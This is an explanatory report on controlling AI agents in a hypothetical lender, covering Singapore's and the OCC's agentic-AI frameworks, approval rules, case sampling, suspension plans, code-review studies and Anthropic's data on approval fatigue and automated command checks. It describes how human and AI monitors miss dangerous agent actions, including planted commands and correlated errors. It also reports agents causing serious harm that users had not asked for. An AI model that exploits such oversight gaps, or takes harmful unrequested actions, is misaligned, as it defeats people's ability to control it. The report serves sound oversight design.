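Some mistakes are hard to see in any single action. With the seasonal hotel worker, the agent might ask for only three months of bank statements, add them up, mark the file complete and draft a refusal. The arithmetic and the letter would both be fine, but the agent would have asked for too few statements, and a reviewer who saw only the later steps would have no reason to suspect the mistake.

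The law doesn't always treat agents differently from simpler tools. The Future of Privacy Forum (2026), a privacy think tank, pointed out in July that how independently a system operates doesn't affect whether Colorado's statute covers it. The hotel worker could therefore have the same right to a review if the refusal came from 30 actions instead of one score, but the reviewer would need a record of all 30.

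### Limits and approvals

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched a governance framework for agentic AI in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to limit the tools and outside systems an agent can reach, and to manage each agent's identity and access so that people can trace and control what it does.

Under the framework, organisations should also make humans "meaningfully accountable". It recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, which could include deleting data, sending communications or making payments, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New Governance Frameworks Offer a Roadmap for Managing Risks* (2026). Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, was firmer in answer to a parliamentary question, saying that organisations should not allow high-stakes or irreversible actions without human review. The framework also recommends staff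 training and regular audits of human oversight, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

The framework is guidance, and the ministry says it is still watching how different sectors use agents. An update in May added case studies and advice on multi-agent systems, third-party agents and automation bias, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

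The lender would have to decide which communications are important enough to need approval. If its agent sends two emails per case and a person has to approve each one, each reviewer has about 20 emails to approve a day on top of 11 reviews. Most of those emails would be routine requests for documents. A shorter list of communications that need approval might look like this:

| Action | Rule |
|---|---|
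| Read the applicant's file or draft a letter | Allowed; a person checks a sample afterwards |
| Ask the applicant for documents in approved wording | Allowed, up to three times per applicant |
| Change the income figure on file | A reviewer approves it with the documents on screen |
| Send a refusal or pay out a loan | A reviewer approves it after seeing the record of the whole case |
| Delete records or open files outside the case | Blocked |

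Rules for single actions don't stop an agent from repeating a small mistake thousands of times. An agent allowed to correct typing errors could damage 3,000 files overnight by misreading one instruction. The lender could also limit how many files the agent changes, so that it pauses automatically after altering 100 in an hour.

Reviewers' training would have to change too. They would need to practise on complete records of the agent's work, including some where every step looks reasonable but the agent has left something out.

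### Sampling, owners and suspension

The lender can sample finished work to check the actions that nobody approves in advance. It should sample whole cases, because a random 5% of the agent's actions would give reviewers 6,000 actions scattered across nearly 80% of the cases, with hardly any case complete. Reviewers could read 200 complete cases for the same number of actions. By reading each case from beginning to end, they could notice that the agent keeps asking seasonal workers for too few statements.

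Each agent also needs a named owner. The owner should be able to reduce the agent's permissions and pay for enough review, since without those powers they could only report problems to someone else. The lender could record the owner in its registry of AI systems, next to the list of what the agent may do. If the agent runs at night, the owner needs a deputy who works at night.

The owner and deputy need authority to suspend the agent and a plan for the cases it leaves unfinished. An agent stopped halfway through a case may have told an applicant that the file is complete without saving the documents. Someone would have to find the last completed action in each open case and finish the work by hand. At 4,000 cases a month, the agent starts about 200 a working day, so even a short suspension could leave dozens to sort out.

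### Does bank guidance cover agents?

SR 26-2, the US guidance on model risk, does not cover AI agents. The Federal Reserve and the other regulators call them "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave each bank to determine the controls through its own risk management. The Daily Record (2026) reported that in April the regulators were also planning a formal request for information on banks' use of such systems.

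On 4 November the OCC (2026) published a framework for its examiners that applies mainly to generative and agentic AI. It calls AI "super intelligence", in line with a recent executive order. The framework suggests that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure grow, even when the technology is simple. For example, a basic rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents.

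Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the framework distinguishes two kinds of oversight. With a human in the loop, a person approves an output or action before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, a person monitors the system and has the authority and "practical ability" to intervene. At the lender, an employee who reads the agent's alerts each morning would not have that ability if the agent had already sent its letters overnight.

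The framework also suggests that banks document what an agent may do, name accountable owners, and test how they would suspend it and recover. But it creates no requirements for banks. If the lender were a national bank, the model risk guidance would cover its credit model, while the examiners' framework would cover the agent that prepared the file for the same loan.

### What happened to review at one software company

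Software companies offer some of the best evidence on review when AI does much of the work. Programmers propose changes to shared code in pull requests, and a colleague normally reviews each one before it takes effect.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 programmers at one company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling output with AI within a year. By April 2026 the average programmer was proposing 44.3 changes a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of changes as written by AI.

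The total number of changes grew 3.1-fold, partly because the company had more programmers. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many changes to review. The median length of a change also rose, from 35 lines to 61.

| Share of changes that received | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
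| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 changes in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. The number reviewed by a person rose from 89 to roughly 210, but the number that no person reviewed also rose, from 11 to about 100. Most of the extra human reviews were approvals without comment. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled.

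A reviewer who approves a change without comment may still have read it carefully, since good code may not need any. The share of changes that programmers later reversed did not rise, and bug fixes did not become unusually common after AI-written changes. This is evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but it can't rule out slower damage, because neither measure captures security incidents or code that becomes harder to maintain.

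The company's target counted completed changes and did not measure how people reviewed them. He and colleagues recommend planning review capacity as carefully as output. They suggest setting targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, deciding in advance which changes can skip human review, and keeping a record of the code that people no longer read. A lender that measured its agent only by completed files could miss the same shift in review.

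This was one company with unlimited AI budgets, but open-source projects show some of the same pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI-related code from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of changes with no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a small number of very productive people may account for it. Among contributors the study calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30%. Their rate had been only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, so agents can't explain all of the difference.

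### How often people approve what agents ask

Approving an agent's actions one by one strains reviewers' attention as well as their capacity. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, can ask for permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In an earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic called the loss of attention that results from repeated requests "approval fatigue".

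Most commands are safe, so a 97% approval rate could be about right. To test what people would do with a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous one. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 13.6% rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests.

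The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than real users would. Anthropic also published the results to support a product that replaces most of these requests with an automated check. Even so, the detection rate was very low, and the test measured it directly by planting an error, which none of the investigations of hiring or probation did.

People look harder at some requests than others. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which suggests that they read them. Some of those users presumably wanted a different approach, so the figure doesn't measure how well people spot danger. The lender might learn more by asking a reviewer to approve the agent's plan for a difficult case, including which documents it would request, than by asking her to approve each email.

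### Should AI help with the reviewing?

An AI system could check all 120,000 of the agent's actions at the lender, which the lender's human reviewers cannot do, and would apply the same standard throughout. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and its performance did not decline in longer sessions. Anthropic does not report how many safe commands the check wrongly blocked.

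Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose which mode to work in, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Another weakness is that an AI model graded the harm.

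More automated review doesn't necessarily leave people with less to do. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a study of programmers, found no evidence that AI review removes the difficulties caused by a higher volume of changes. Its interviews suggest that teams may adopt AI review because they are already overloaded. Programmers also spend time on the AI's output, and 89% say they check whether its comments are valid.

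That habit protects against false alarms. It does much less about problems the AI reviewer never mentions, since there is no comment to check.

Two AI systems may also make the same mistake. Suppose the lender's agent gets 200 of its 4,000 monthly cases wrong, and a second AI system catches 89% of ordinary errors. If the two systems' errors are unrelated, 22 wrong cases get through. But if half of the agent's errors come from the three-month income figure and the second system relies on the same figure, it could miss all 100 of those and 11 of the others, so 111 would get through. The Federal Reserve's guidance describes this risk for ordinary models, where shared data, assumptions or methods can affect several at once.

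There is less evidence on how often AI reviewers share errors with the systems they check. In Anthropic's results, the automated check and human testers shared some errors. The check missed 116 dangerous commands, and testers caught only six of these, compared with about 16 if the two had missed commands independently. Adding a tester's approval to the automated check would have raised detection only from 89.0% to 89.6%. This is a reason for the lender not to have a person quickly approve whatever the machine has passed. A person would add more by looking at evidence the machine did not have.

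A second AI system also gives reviewers another machine to defer to. A reviewer who sees "no problems found" beside a loan file has a reason to read the file less closely. Silent approvals grew as automated review spread at the company that He and colleagues studied, but workloads doubled at the same time and could explain the growth equally well. In the trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, however, cues that included other models' ratings helped the physicians. Whether a second AI opinion helps probably depends on how the organisation presents it and how much time reviewers have.

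The lender can reduce both risks. It could buy the second system from a different developer and give it the original bank statements instead of the agent's summary. Reviewers could record a provisional decision before they see the second system's result. The lender should also test the AI reviewer with planted errors, as it does for people, and include cases where the agent failed to ask for something. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves.

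Colorado's stricter rule, which bans automated help in appeals, is easier to justify for appeals than for an agent's daily work. The lender expects about 500 appeals a month, few enough for people to read properly, and each comes from someone who has already had an adverse decision from a machine. A second model with the same fault as the first could confirm that decision. But under the ban, a tired reviewer may miss a document that software would have found.

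The ban is harder to apply when an agent only collects the evidence, because choosing which documents to request also influences the result, as with the hotel worker's three months of statements. On appeal, the lender would be safer if the reviewer herself decided which documents to request.
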